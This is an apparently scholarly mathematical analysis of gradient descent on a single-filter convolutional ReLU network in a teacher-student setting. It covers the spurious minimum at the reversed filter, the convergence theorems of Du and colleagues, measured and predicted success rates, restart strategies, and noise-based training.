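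The explanation by halves also applies to the step function, which is a constant ½ plus half the sign of t. Reversing the filter and the output weights preserves the sign half and negates the constant half. Only if the output weights sum to zero do the constants cancel, so that the reversed network computes exactly the teacher's function. The point that Yin and colleagues classify as spurious then has zero loss and is a second global minimum. The ReLU has no such exception, because the absolute values on different patches vary independently and do not cancel.

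### The saddles between the two minima

When there is a spurious minimum, the parabola peaks between the two ends. At the peak, the output alignment is zero, so the gradient with respect to the filter is zero, and the output weights are optimal for that angle. Every filter direction at this critical angle therefore gives a stationary point, which Lemma 5.1 leaves out. These points are saddles because the loss is at a minimum with respect to the output weights, but falls when the filter turns in either direction and the output weights are adjusted to stay optimal.

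For k = 4 and a* = (1, 1, 1, −1), g_c is 3/5.14 ≈ 0.583, which corresponds to a filter angle of 107°.

| Point | Filter angle | Output weights | Output alignment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | 0° | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 4 | 0 |
| Saddle | 107° | (0.194, 0.194, 0.194, 0.583) | 0 | 0.814 |
| Spurious minimum | 180° | (0.011, 0.011, 0.011, 0.945) | −0.912 | 0.772 |

At the spurious minimum, the student gives almost no weight to the first three patches and has the wrong sign on the fourth. The teacher subtracts σ(t₄) and the student adds 0.945 σ(−t₄), but both contributions decrease as t₄ increases, the teacher's when t₄ is positive and the student's when it is negative.

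Any continuous path from the spurious minimum to the global one must pass through a filter angle of 107°, where the loss is at least 0.814 whatever the output weights. The loss at the spurious minimum is 0.772, so the barrier is 0.042 high. In the example with two patches, the saddle is at 90° and all its output weights are zero, so its loss is that of a network that always outputs zero, and the barrier is about 0.074.

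The critical angle depends on the teacher. With k = 4, it is 90° at r = 0, 107° at r = 1, 122° at r = 1.5 and 151° at r = 1.9. At the threshold r = 1.95, it reaches 180°, where the saddles merge with the spurious minimum and leave a single saddle at the reversed filter. As k grows with r fixed, g_c approaches 1 and the critical angle moves back towards 90°.

The saddles at the peak are strict, unlike the saddle of the fixed-output network. Changing the filter angle and the output weights together gives a direction of negative curvature, so a run normally escapes them quickly. The starting points from which gradient descent would converge to a saddle form the border between the two basins of attraction. This border depends on the output weights as well as on whether the filter is at the critical angle, because a run usually starts with output weights that are far from optimal for its filter.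 For example, a filter at 150° still turns towards the teacher's, at least at first, if the output alignment is positive.

### A very flat minimum

Near the reversed filter, the loss hardly depends on the filter's direction. Let δ = π − φ be the angle that still separates the filter from the exactly reversed direction. As at the saddle of the fixed-output network, g is about δ³/3 when δ is small. At the output weights ã, the loss exceeds its value at the minimum by about

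|ã·a*| δ³/(6π)

In the two-patch example, a filter 0.1 radians (about 6°) from the reversed direction has a loss only 0.00005 above the minimum. At half a radian the difference is 0.006, and at a full radian, with the output weights readjusted, it is 0.038, which is half the height of the barrier.

An ordinary minimum is quadratic, so gradient descent approaches it by a roughly constant factor per step. Here the filter's gradient has length |a·a*| δ sin δ/(2π‖v‖), which shrinks as δ². One step with step size η changes the angle by this length times η/‖v‖, so

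δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ − κδₜ², where κ = η|ã·a*|/(2π‖v‖²)

Each step adds about κ to 1/δ, so after t steps δ is about 1/(1/δ₀ + κt), where δ₀ is the initial value of δ. In the long run, δ shrinks in proportion to 1/t and the excess loss in proportion to 1/t³. Weight normalisation makes v longer, but this does not change these rates because the total increase in ‖v‖² is finite.

In the example with two patches, with η = 0.1 and ‖v‖ = 1, κ is about 0.015. Reducing δ from 0.5 to 0.1 takes roughly 540 steps, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes another 6,100, and reducing it tenfold again takes about 61,000. Near the teacher's filter, with correct output weights and the same step size, the angle shrinks by 10% per step, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 steps.

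This affects how an experimenter recognises a failed run. The filter angle may still be visibly below 180° after thousands of steps, long after the loss has become constant to several decimal places. At δ = 0.01, the gradient is only about 0.000015, although the loss is still 78% of the zero network's loss.

The second derivatives also don't determine whether the reversed point is a spurious minimum or a saddle, because they are the same for every teacher. At the reversed filter, the Hessian is (11ᵀ + (π − 1)I)/2π in the directions of the output weights and zero in the directions of the filter. The two cases differ only in the cubic term, whose sign is opposite to that of the output alignment.

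## How does the random start decide which minimum is reached?

Gradient descent turns the filter towards the teacher's while the output alignment a·a* is positive, and away from it while the alignment is negative. The starting weights set the initial sign, but training can change it, so the outcome depends on whether the alignment becomes positive before the filter has turned too far. Du and colleagues found three conditions on the starting weights that keep the alignment positive throughout training. Their proposed random start meets all three with probability 1/4.

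### The two updates

Let the teacher's filter have length 1 and let η be the step size. With weight normalisation, one step of gradient descent is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ − (η/2π) [ (11ᵀ + (π − 1)I) aₜ − (11ᵀ + (g(φₜ) − 1)I) a* ]

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + (η/(2π‖vₜ‖)) (aₜ·a*) (π − φₜ) (I − vₜvₜᵀ/‖vₜ‖²) w*

The last bracket leaves only the part of w* perpendicular to v, so the step pushes v sideways and turns it through an angle τ, where

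tan τ = ηλₜ sin φₜ, with λₜ = (aₜ·a*)(π − φₜ)/(2π‖vₜ‖²)

Every factor except the output alignment is positive when φ is strictly between 0 and π, so τ has the same sign as the alignment. When the alignment is positive, the filter angle shrinks (Lemma 5.2 of Du and colleagues). The lemma requires a small step because a large one could move the filter past w*. This cannot happen if η(a·a*) is below 2‖v‖².

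Gradient descent lengthens v, which slows the change in its direction. Under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, v keeps its length, as *Optimization Theory for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers* (2020) explains. Salimans and Kingma saw a practical benefit in the lengthening because, if the step size is too large, v grows quickly until its direction changes by a reasonable amount at each step.

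### Three conditions that sustain themselves

Theorem 4.1 of Du and colleagues guarantees that gradient descent reaches the global minimum if the step size is small enough and the starting weights satisfy

- a₀·a* > 0 (the output alignment is positive)
- φ₀ < π/2 (the filter is less than a right angle from the teacher's)
- |S₀| ≤ |S*| (the student's output weights have a sum no larger in size than the teacher's)

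The theorem holds for any teacher, including teachers with a spurious minimum. Its proof shows that if the conditions hold at one step, they hold at the next.

The angle condition is the easiest, because a positive alignment can only reduce φ. For the alignment, take the inner product of the first update with a*:

aₜ₊₁·a* = (1 − η(π − 1)/2π) aₜ·a* + (η/2π)(g(φₜ) − 1)‖a*‖² + (η/2π) S*(S* − Sₜ)

Du and colleagues misprint ‖a*‖² as ‖aₜ‖² in the main text, but their appendix is correct. The first term is positive if η is below 2. The second is positive because g exceeds 1 at every angle below π/2. The last is non-negative as long as Sₜ has not overshot S*. Their sum, the alignment at the next step, is therefore positive, which proves Lemma 5.3.

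To rule out overshooting, add up the entries of the first update. The gap between the sums then follows

S* − Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − η(k + π − 1)/2π)(S* − Sₜ) + (η/2π)(π − g(φₜ)) S*

Suppose S* is positive and the gap is currently non-negative. If η is below 2π/(k + π − 1), both terms on the right are non-negative, because g never exceeds π. The sum therefore approaches the teacher's sum from below and never passes it. If S* is negative, the same argument works with the signs reversed. This is Lemma 5.4, and its bound on η is why the permitted step size falls as 1/k.

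The argument fails when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. In that range g is below 1, so the second term of the alignment update is negative and can outweigh the term with the sums. The alignment may then change sign, and the filter starts to turn back.

Alignment that stays positive is not enough to guarantee convergence, because it could shrink toward zero while the filter is still turning. But each update sets the alignment to a weighted average of its current value and (g(φₜ) − 1)‖a*‖²/(π − 1), plus a non-negative term. The second quantity in the average grows as the angle shrinks. The alignment therefore never falls below the smaller of its starting value and (g(φ₀) − 1)‖a*‖²/(π − 1), so the filter keeps turning until φ reaches 0. The output weights can then converge only to a*.

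### A slow phase and a fast one

The turning angle τ gives the exact change in the filter's error. Expanding sin(φₜ − τ) yields

sin²φₜ₊₁ = sin²φₜ (1 − ηλₜ cos φₜ)² / (1 + η²λₜ² sin²φₜ)

Du and colleagues prove a simpler bound in Lemma 5.5, which states that for small steps, sin²φₜ₊₁ is at most (1 − ηλₜ cos φₜ) sin²φₜ. At a random start both λ and cos φ are usually small, so the factor is close to 1 and the bound guarantees little progress. Later the alignment is of order ‖a*‖² and cos φ is of order 1, so the factor is at most 1 − ηC‖a*‖² for some constant C, and sin²φ decays geometrically.

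Theorem 4.1 turns this into two step counts. The slow phase lasts at most

O( 1/(η β₀ cos φ₀) + 1/η ) steps, where β₀ is the smaller of a₀·a* and (g(φ₀) − 1)‖a*‖²

After that, up to logarithmic factors in the teacher's size, it takes

O( (1/(η‖a*‖²) + 1/η) log(1/ε) ) steps

to bring the loss below ε‖a*‖². The term 1/(η‖a*‖²) is the time the filter needs, and the term 1/η is the time the output weights need once the filter is nearly right.

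Du and colleagues plot a run with k = 20 patches of p = 25 numbers. In about the first 10 iterations, the prediction error and the gap between the sums fell quickly. For roughly the next 200, everything improved slowly, and then all the measured errors fell at a much faster, geometric rate. The early drop occurs because, with k = 20, each update multiplies the gap between the sums by about 1 − 3.5η, while the deviations of the output weights from their average adjust at a rate of only 0.34η. The student's average output is therefore roughly right long before its filter points in the right direction.

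The theorem's bound exaggerates how long the slow phase lasts. Near a right angle sin²φ is almost flat, so it barely registers a turn that is well under way. The turn itself, τ, contains no factor of cos φ, and what holds it back is the weak alignment. We can estimate the delay in the worst case, a teacher whose output weights sum to zero. Its saddle has a filter angle of 90° and output weights of zero. Let ψ = π/2 − φ be the filter's head start over a right angle, and let A be the alignment. For small ψ and A, and with time measured as η times the number of steps, the two updates become

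dA/dt = −0.341 A + ¼‖a*‖² ψ and dψ/dt = ¼ A

Each quantity makes the other grow, and both eventually grow exponentially. With a* = (1, −1) the growth rate is 0.222, so at η = 0.1 a tenfold increase takes about 105 steps. The slow phase therefore lengthens only logarithmically as the starting signal shrinks, as expected near a strict saddle, whereas the theorem's bound grows at least as fast as 1/cos²φ₀. For other teachers of the same size, the term with the sums can only strengthen the alignment and shorten the slow phase.

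The step size in the theorem is conservative too. It has to shrink in proportion to cos φ₀ and to the starting alignment, partly because the proof requires ‖v‖ to stay below 2. A different argument gives the same bound without this restriction. Each step turns v by an angle τ and multiplies ‖v‖² by 1 + tan²τ, and in a successful run the angles add up to less than a right angle. If tan τ never exceeds ½, the sum of tan²τ is below 0.85 and ‖v‖ stays below 1.6. From the random starts described next, the alignment never exceeds ‖a*‖² + S*², so η ≤ 1/(‖a*‖² + S*²) is small enough to keep tan τ at or below ½.

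### Four choices of sign

Du and colleagues draw v uniformly from the unit sphere and a uniformly from the ball of radius |S*|/√k to satisfy the three conditions without knowing the teacher's weights. This radius ensures that the condition on the sums holds, because the sum of a's k entries is at most √k times the length of a in absolute value.

The remaining conditions depend on the signs of v and a. Replacing v by −v changes the filter angle from φ to π − φ. Replacing a by −a reverses the output alignment without changing the size of the sum. So among the four starts (v, a), (v, −a), (−v, a) and (−v, −a), exactly one has both an acute angle and a positive alignment, except in borderline cases of probability zero. This is the first part of Theorem 4.2. Running gradient descent from all four is certain to find the global minimum, provided the step size is small enough. Since the distributions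 of v and a are symmetric, all four starts are equally likely, so a single random start succeeds with probability at least 1/4.

The second part of the theorem says that the starting signal is usually not too weak. The alignment is of order |S*|‖a*‖/k, and Du and colleagues give the angle as φ₀ = Θ(1/√p). This must be a slip for cos φ₀ = Θ(1/√p), because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which puts the angle close to π/2. With p = 25, a typical cosine is 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 78°, whereas an angle of 0.2 radians would be 11° and would almost never occur. *The Noisy Power Method* (Hardt and Price, 2013), which they cite for this step, likewise describes the correlation between a random start and its target as vanishing with the dimension. The rest of the proof needs only the corrected version, because a signal that falls as a power of k and p leads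 to a polynomial number of steps.

In high dimensions, about 8% of random starts have |cos φ₀| below a tenth of 1/√p, however large p is. These starts still reach the global minimum if their signs are right, but Theorem 4.1's upper bound on the number of steps is much larger for them.

An example shows how much the guarantee of 1/4 leaves out. The teacher has a* = (1, 1, 1, −1), for which S* = 2 and the starting radius is 1. The start has a = (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4), with sum 0.2 and alignment 1, and a filter at 80° to the teacher's. Computing the updates numerically with very small steps gives these outcomes.

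| Start | Filter angle | Output alignment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (v, a) | 80° | 1 | Global minimum |
| (−v, a) | 100° | 1 | Global minimum |
| (v, −a) | 80° | −1 | Global minimum |
| (−v, −a) | 100° | −1 | Spurious minimum |

Only (v, a) meets the three conditions at the start. From (−v, a) the alignment is positive and the filter starts at 100°, below this teacher's critical angle of 107°, so it turns to below 90° and the conditions are met later. From (v, −a) the filter first turns away from the teacher's, to about 89°, but the student's sum rises towards the teacher's and pulls the alignment above zero before the filter reaches 90°, so the conditions then hold. From (−v, −a) the alignment also starts to rise, but it is still about −0.5 when the filter passes 107°. Beyond that angle the best output weights have a negative alignment, and the filter keeps turning to 180°.

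### When one of the four must fail

Theorem 4.3 is the counterpart for failure. It says that if the sum ratio r is small enough, then with high probability one of the four sign choices leads gradient descent to the spurious minimum. The conditions on that start are a negative alignment, |S₀| ≤ |S*| and

g(φ₀) ≤ 1 − 2r

Again the proof goes from one step to the next. A negative alignment increases φ, which lowers g, so the condition on g continues to hold. In the alignment update, S*(S* − Sₜ) is at most 2S*², and it reaches this value when the student's sum is −S*. The last two terms therefore add up to at most (η/2π)‖a*‖²(g(φₜ) − 1 + 2r), which isn't positive, and the alignment stays negative. (The printed proof assumes a positive alignment at this point, where it needs a negative one.)

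Zhou and colleagues summarise the two theorems as giving a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 when r is small enough for both to apply. Strictly, the upper limit is slightly higher, because there is a small chance that Theorem 4.3 doesn't apply to the draw.

A spurious minimum exists for many more teachers than the theorem covers. Since g is never negative, the theorem's condition can hold only if r is at most ½. In practice r has to be much smaller, because a random filter starts close to a right angle with the teacher's, where g is close to 1. With p = 25 and a typical cosine of −0.2, g(φ₀) is 0.706 and the condition becomes r ≤ 0.147. With 20 patches, the spurious minimum exists for every r below 7.05. This threshold doesn't depend on p, but the theorem's limit on r falls roughly as 0.8/√p as p grows, which is why Du and colleagues write the assumption as r < 1/poly(p).

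Part of this difference comes from the worst-case bound on the sums. The student's sum can equal −S* at the start, but it soon settles near S*(k + g − 1)/(k + π − 1). With this value in place of −S*, the last two terms of the alignment update are negative whenever g is below g_c, the critical value at which the loss with the best output weights peaks. A proof that bounded the sum only after it settled could therefore cover larger values of r.

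The rest of the difference is real, because a typical filter starts near 90° and may be far from the critical angle. The probability that a random start leads to the spurious minimum is never zero, though. If the filter starts within a small angle δ of the reversed direction, it turns slowly, at a rate proportional to δ², so the output weights have time to settle near their best values for a reversed filter. Below the existence threshold, those values have a negative alignment, and the filter then turns the rest of the way to the reversed direction.

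### A starting scale that depends on the teacher

The radius of the random start, |S*|/√k, depends on the teacher's output weights, which are what the student is supposed to learn. Du and colleagues suggest guessing a scale and halving it whenever a run fails, so that the start eventually becomes small enough. But a run may also fail because the start has the wrong signs, which halving doesn't fix, so at each scale one would have to try all four sign combinations or draw afresh several times.

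If the teacher's output weights sum to zero, the radius is also zero, and no number of halvings reaches it. All the output weights then start at 0, so the alignment is 0 and neither theorem applies. In the first step, the filter does not move and the output weights become (η/2π)(g(φ₀) − 1)a*. Their alignment is positive if φ₀ is below a right angle and negative if it is above. By symmetry, a random start is equally likely to give either sign, so half of runs succeed and half fail. This agrees with the success rate of 0.50 that Du and colleagues measured for such teachers.

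The same calculation offers a way round the problem for every teacher. Start with all output weights at zero and only the filter random. After one step the output alignment is

(η/2π)‖a*‖² (r + g(φ₀) − 1)

If φ₀ is below a right angle, this is positive, and for a small step size the student's sum is still smaller in magnitude than the teacher's. All three conditions of Theorem 4.1 therefore hold from the first step onwards, without any knowledge of S*. Running gradient descent from v and then from −v is enough to find the global minimum, and a single run succeeds with probability at least ½. The output weights can start at zero because the network has only one filter and each output weight applies to a different patch. In a fully connected network whose filters started out equal, zero output weights would leave nothing to distinguish the hidden units.

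### Training without weight normalisation

Weight normalisation is an assumption of the proofs and not a feature of most training runs. Without it the filter's length is free, and the scaling freedom between the layers returns. Under gradient flow, however, one quantity remains fixed:

‖a‖² − ‖w‖² = constant

The output is proportional to a when w is fixed, and to ‖w‖ when a and the filter's direction are fixed, so a·∇ₐℓ and w·∇_wℓ both equal the average of the error times the output. The squared lengths of the two layers therefore change at the same rate. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* for ReLU networks of any depth, with any pattern of shared or missing weights within a layer. Their proof covers this network.

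Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, showed that ReLU networks with two convolutional layers have no further laws of this kind that hold for every data set. They also showed that with steps of finite size η, the difference drifts by at most an amount proportional to η² times the number of steps, as long as the gradients stay bounded. A fixed training time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the drift over that time is at most proportional to η.

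To see what this means for the filter, write q = ‖w‖a for the output weights that the network would have if its filter had length 1. Gradient flow then turns the filter at the rate

dφ/dt = −(q·a*)(π − φ) sin φ/(2π‖w‖²)

Since q·a* has the same sign as a·a*, the output alignment still determines which way the filter turns, and the imbalance between the layers determines how fast. If two networks compute the same function, the filter turns faster in the one with the shorter filter and larger output weights.

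The proof of Theorem 4.1 doesn't carry over unchanged to a network whose filter isn't normalised. A positive alignment and an acute angle still sustain each other as long as the student's sum doesn't exceed the teacher's sum, S*. But when the filter grows, it scales up all the entries of q together. If their average is already right and their deviations are still too small, this growth can push the student's sum past S*, which Lemma 5.4 rules out for the normalised network. This leaves a gap in the proof but doesn't show that such runs fail.

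There is also a new way to fail. When the filter is very short, the loss differs from that of a network that outputs zero by about

−(‖w‖/2π) [ (g(φ) − 1) a·a* + S·S* ]

If the bracket is negative at every angle, any short filter gives a higher loss than a zero filter, and gradient flow shrinks it to zero. For a* = (1, 1, 1, −1) and a = (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the bracket runs from −3 at φ = π to about −6.1 at φ = 0. The point with w = 0 and these output weights is therefore a local minimum, with loss 1, compared with 0.772 at the spurious minimum of the normalised network. Weight normalisation excludes such points because it fixes the filter's length at 1. The conservation law can also prevent collapse. It keeps ‖w‖² from falling below ‖w₀‖² − ‖a₀‖², so a filter that starts longer than the vector of output weights cannot shrink to zero.

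*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) studies plain gradient flow on the learned-output network with a single patch (k = 1), which is one ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs, a trainable filter and a trainable output weight. The paper proves that the neuron converges to the teacher for every value of the imbalance a² − ‖w‖², provided that its output weight starts with the teacher's sign (positive, in the paper's set-up) and its filter does not start exactly parallel or opposite to the teacher's. The sign matters because, if the imbalance is positive, a² can never fall below it, so an output weight that starts negative stays negative and cannot match a positive teacher.

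Wang also measured how the imbalance affects training speed. Two neurons with imbalances +D and −D can start out computing the same function, but for large D the one with the larger output weight aligns with the teacher in a time of order 1/D, while the other takes a time of order D. The second neuron is therefore slower by a factor of order D², but the outcome is the same.

The one-patch case is easy because its sum ratio is always 1, exactly at the threshold, and there is no spurious minimum at a reversed filter. Wang's results for larger networks concern several neurons that each have their own filter, which is a different problem from one filter shared by several patches. For the shared filter, the conservation law and the sign rule hold without weight normalisation, but neither these results nor Wang's theorems establish how often gradient flow reaches the teacher.

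## How often does gradient descent fail, and what do restarts buy?

Gradient descent fails in up to half of runs, most often when the teacher's output weights nearly cancel. Theorem 4.2 of Du and colleagues guarantees a success probability of at least 1/4, but in their simulations no teacher had a success rate below 0.50. At these rates, a few restarts almost always find the global minimum, as long as the experimenter can tell a failed run from a successful one.

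### The measured success rates

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues used a filter with p = 6 entries and varied the number of patches k and the teacher's sum ratio r. For each of 36 combinations of k and r, they ran gradient descent from 5,000 random starts, drawn as in Theorem 4.2, and counted the runs that reached the global minimum. The table shows their results next to the existence threshold (k + π − 1)/π. The teacher has a spurious minimum when r is below this threshold.

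| Patches k | Threshold for r | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 9 | r = 16 | r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 | 12.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| 49 | 16.3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 21.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 81 | 26.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 32.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

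With 5,000 runs, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.007, so a difference of 0.01 between two cells could easily be due to chance.

The measured success rate is 1 for every teacher not under its threshold and below 1 for every teacher under it, except k = 49 with r = 16. That teacher is just under its threshold of 16.3, but its measured rate is also 1. It has a spurious minimum with a tiny basin of attraction. The estimate below gives about 11 failures in 5,000 runs, which would round to a success rate of 1.00.

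The success rate rises with r and falls with k. Du and colleagues expected the rise with r, because their proof of failure applies only when r is small. They called the fall with k an open problem.

### A rough prediction

The loss formula yields an estimate of these rates. The following calculation uses the published formulas but does not appear in the paper.

Suppose the output weights settle at their best values for the current filter much faster than the filter turns. The loss then depends only on the filter angle, and as a function of g(φ) it is the downward parabola found earlier, with its peak at

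g_c = 1 − (π − 1)r/(k + π − 1 − r)

Gradient descent moves down whichever side of the peak it starts on. A run therefore succeeds if g(φ₀) exceeds g_c, or equivalently if the starting angle φ₀ is below the critical angle.

It remains to find the share of random filters below that angle. In p dimensions, the angle between a random direction and a fixed one has a density proportional to sin^(p−2) φ. For p = 6, integrating sin⁴ φ gives the share of starts with an angle below φ:

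φ/π − 2 sin(2φ)/(3π) + sin(4φ)/(12π)

For k = 25 and r = 4, g_c = 1 − 8.57/23.14 = 0.630, which corresponds to a critical angle of 104.9°. The three terms, 0.583, 0.105 and 0.023, add up to a predicted success rate of 0.71. Du and colleagues measured 0.73.

The next table groups some of the cells by r/k.

| r/k | k | r | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
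| 0.04 | 100 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.11 | 36 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.11 | 81 | 9 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 0.16 | 25 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.16 | 100 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 36 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 25 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

In all 36 cells, the prediction is within about 0.02 of the measurement.

This explains why the success rate falls as k grows. When k is large, g_c and the success rate depend almost entirely on r/k. Adding patches while holding r fixed lowers r/k and moves the critical angle back towards 90°. Half of all random filters start below 90°, so the success rate falls towards one half. To keep it steady, r would have to grow in proportion to k. At r = 0, g_c is exactly 1 and the predicted success rate is one half. The symmetry argument for these teachers gives exactly the same rate without the assumption about speeds.

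The critical angle is at least 90°, so the predicted success rate is at least one half. The guarantee of 1/4 is lower because it doesn't count starts that recover.

The calculation also predicts that the success rate rises with filter size p, which this experiment did not vary. The critical angle does not depend on p, but random filters in higher dimensions start closer to 90°, so fewer start beyond the critical angle. For k = 25 and r = 4, the predicted success rate is 0.58 with p = 2, 0.71 with p = 6 and 0.90 with p = 25. This fits Theorem 4.3, whose proof of failure requires a smaller r as p grows.

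### When the assumption holds

The assumption about speeds is called the two-timescale regime. In *Leveraging the two-timescale regime to demonstrate convergence of neural networks*, Marion and Berthier (2023) gave the inner layer a much smaller step size than the outer one, so that the output weights stay close to the best linear fit. They proved that, for networks learning piecewise constant functions of one variable, gradient flow in this regime gets arbitrarily close to the target with high probability, given enough neurons and a sharp enough nonlinearity. In the convolutional network, the regime makes the outcome predictable but does not remove the barrier between the two minima.

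*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption for fully connected networks with two hidden ReLU neurons. It found no spurious minimum when the teacher's two output weights were equal, but found spurious minima when they had opposite signs. The sum ratio has a similar effect here, since it is largest when the output weights are equal and small when they cancel.

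When both layers have the same step size, the approximation is good if the teacher's output weights are small and gets worse as they grow. This is because the filter turns at a rate proportional to the output alignment, which grows with ‖a*‖², while the output weights settle at a rate that doesn't depend on the teacher.

The prediction should mostly underestimate the success rate. With many patches, the sum of the student's output weights approaches the teacher's sum long before the individual weights settle. This tends to make the alignment positive for a while, even if the filter starts slightly beyond the critical angle, and in that time the filter may turn back far enough for gradient descent to succeed. Most of the measured rates are indeed slightly higher than predicted.

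### Other measurements

Liu and colleagues measured the success rate again as a baseline for a different network. They used p = 8, a step size of 0.1, and seven values of k from 16 to 100, with 5,000 runs for each k. The success rates were between 0.52 and 0.55. Simon Du co-wrote both papers, so the two measurements are not fully independent.

Their teachers had output weights of 1 and −1 in nearly equal numbers, with an occasional 0, so r was between 0.25 and 0.36. The teacher with the largest r had the highest success rate, 0.553, and one with r = 0.25 had the lowest, 0.519. The measured average is 0.536, while the calculation above predicts 0.51, and the difference is too large to be chance. The calculation's assumption is poor for these teachers because the squared length of their output weight vector, ‖a*‖², is between 16 and 99, which makes the filter turn quickly while the output weights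 are still settling.

Zhou and colleagues also report success rates for plain gradient descent in the same 36 settings as Du and colleagues, but with 1,000 runs per setting. All 36 rates equal the earlier ones to two decimals. When the success rate is near one half, a new set of 1,000 runs would match to two decimals only about one time in four, so a second experiment would almost certainly not match in all 36 settings. The figures therefore should not count as a replication.

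### How many restarts are enough

If each run succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then n runs all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At the guaranteed rate of 1/4, 16 runs all fail with probability 1.002%, which is close enough to 1% for practical purposes, but a strict 99% chance of at least one success takes 17 runs. Reaching 99% takes 7 runs at a rate of 1/2 (with a 0.8% chance that all fail), 4 runs at 0.73, and 2 runs at 0.90.

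These numbers apply when the experimenter fixes the number of runs in advance. An experimenter who stops at the first success needs 1/q runs on average, which is 4 at the guaranteed success rate and 2 at the lowest measured rate.

Related starting points can replace independent restarts. If gradient descent is run from all four sign combinations of a single random draw, at least one run is certain to reach the global optimum, whereas 17 independent runs give 99% confidence of reaching it. Using two opposite filters with output weights that start at zero also guarantees success.

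After a failed run, the filter points in exactly the wrong direction, so the experimenter can reverse it, set the output weights to zero and run gradient descent again. The filter angle is then close to 0, so the new run meets the conditions of Theorem 4.1 after one step and skips most of the slow phase. This repair depends on the network having only one spurious minimum, at a known place. In the fully connected networks of Huang and colleagues, the correctly directed units have shifted to compensate for the others, so reversing a single filter would not undo the failure.

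### Recognising a failed run

With noiseless labels, any run that settles at a positive loss has failed, so Sandbrink and colleagues counted a run as successful only if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸.

In practice, it is hard to tell when a run has settled, because in the slow phase a run that will eventually succeed can look much like one that is stuck. Success can be confirmed much earlier than failure. Gradient descent with a small enough step never raises the loss, so once the loss is below its value at the spurious minimum, the run cannot end there.

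That value depends on the teacher, but we can find a safe level without knowing the teacher's weights. The two losses to compare are

spurious minimum: ‖a*‖² [π − 2 + πr/(k + π − 1)] / (4(π − 1))

network that always outputs zero: ‖a*‖² (π − 1 + r)/(4π)

For k of at least 4, the ratio of the spurious minimum's loss to the zero network's loss falls as r rises, so it is smallest at the existence threshold, where it equals π²/(k + π² − 1). The zero network's loss is half the mean square of the labels, which can be measured directly. A run has escaped the spurious minimum once its loss is below 29% of the zero network's loss for k = 25, or below 9% for k = 100.

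Independent label noise with mean zero and variance s² raises the lowest possible loss from zero to s²/2. An experimenter who doesn't know s therefore cannot tell whether the final loss comes only from noise or also from a reversed filter.

For example, when k = 100, r = 25 and ‖a*‖ = 1, the loss is 2.16 for the zero network and 0.223 at the spurious minimum. Label noise with a variance of 0.446, about 10% of the mean square of the clean labels, adds 0.223 to every loss, so a successful run on the noisy labels ends at the same loss as a failed run on clean ones.

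Because the network has at most two minima, comparing the final losses of several runs can show which ones reached the global minimum. If the runs end at two different losses, the lower one is the loss at the global minimum. If all n runs end at the same loss, either all succeeded or all failed, and the chance that all failed is again (1 − q)ⁿ.

The experimenter can test any finished run more directly by reversing its filter, computing the best output weights for the reversed filter, which is an ordinary least-squares problem, and comparing the loss before and after. The noise adds the same amount to both losses, so it cancels. The original run had failed if the loss falls, in which case the reversed filter is the right one, and had succeeded if the loss rises.

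## Do noise, shortcut connections or step sizes avoid the spurious minimum?

Noise, shortcut connections and step sizes can all help, mostly for the same reason. A run succeeds if the output alignment becomes positive before the filter has turned too far from the teacher's. Heavy noise helps by blurring the filter so much that the output weights hardly respond to its direction. A very small step size for the filter holds it nearly still while the output weights adjust, but this works only if the filter starts on the right side. The shortcut connection that Liu and colleagues studied provides such a start but doesn't remove the spurious minimum, whereas a learned linear path around the ReLUs does remove it.

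### Gradient descent with added noise

Zhou and colleagues shift the weights at random before computing each gradient. One step of their method, perturbed gradient descent, goes as follows:

1. Draw a random vector ξ uniformly from a ball of radius ρ_w and add it to the filter. Draw ε from a ball of radius ρ_a and add it to the output weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the population loss at the shifted weights, w + ξ and a + ε.
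3. Use this gradient to update the original weights, w and a. For the filter, keep only the part of the gradient perpendicular to w, and rescale the new filter to length 1.

The radii start large and shrink in stages, which is known as noise annealing.

Their theorem covers two phases of training. In the first, ρ_w is a large multiple of kp² and ρ_a is a constant. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, a polynomial number of steps brings the output alignment to at least the order of ‖a*‖²/p and the filter angle to at most 75°. The noise is still far too strong for convergence at this point. In the second phase, ρ_w drops to the order of γ/(kp), where γ is the desired accuracy, and the squared distances of both layers from the teacher's weights fall to the order of γ. The output weights improve before the filter in the first phase, but the filter converges first in the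 second because the output weights can only be as accurate as the filter allows.

The guarantee holds for every initial filter direction, including the exactly reversed one, and for all initial output weights of length at most |S*|/√k. With 25 or more patches, the spurious minimum always lies outside this set because its output weights are too long. The proof still covers starting at the spurious minimum, because it uses the length limit only to bound the sum of the output weights, and the spurious minimum satisfies that bound.

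The step size must be at most on the order of 1/(k⁴p⁶). For k = 25 and p = 6, k⁴p⁶ is about 18 billion, so the theorem shows that the running time is polynomial but gives little idea of how long it is in practice.
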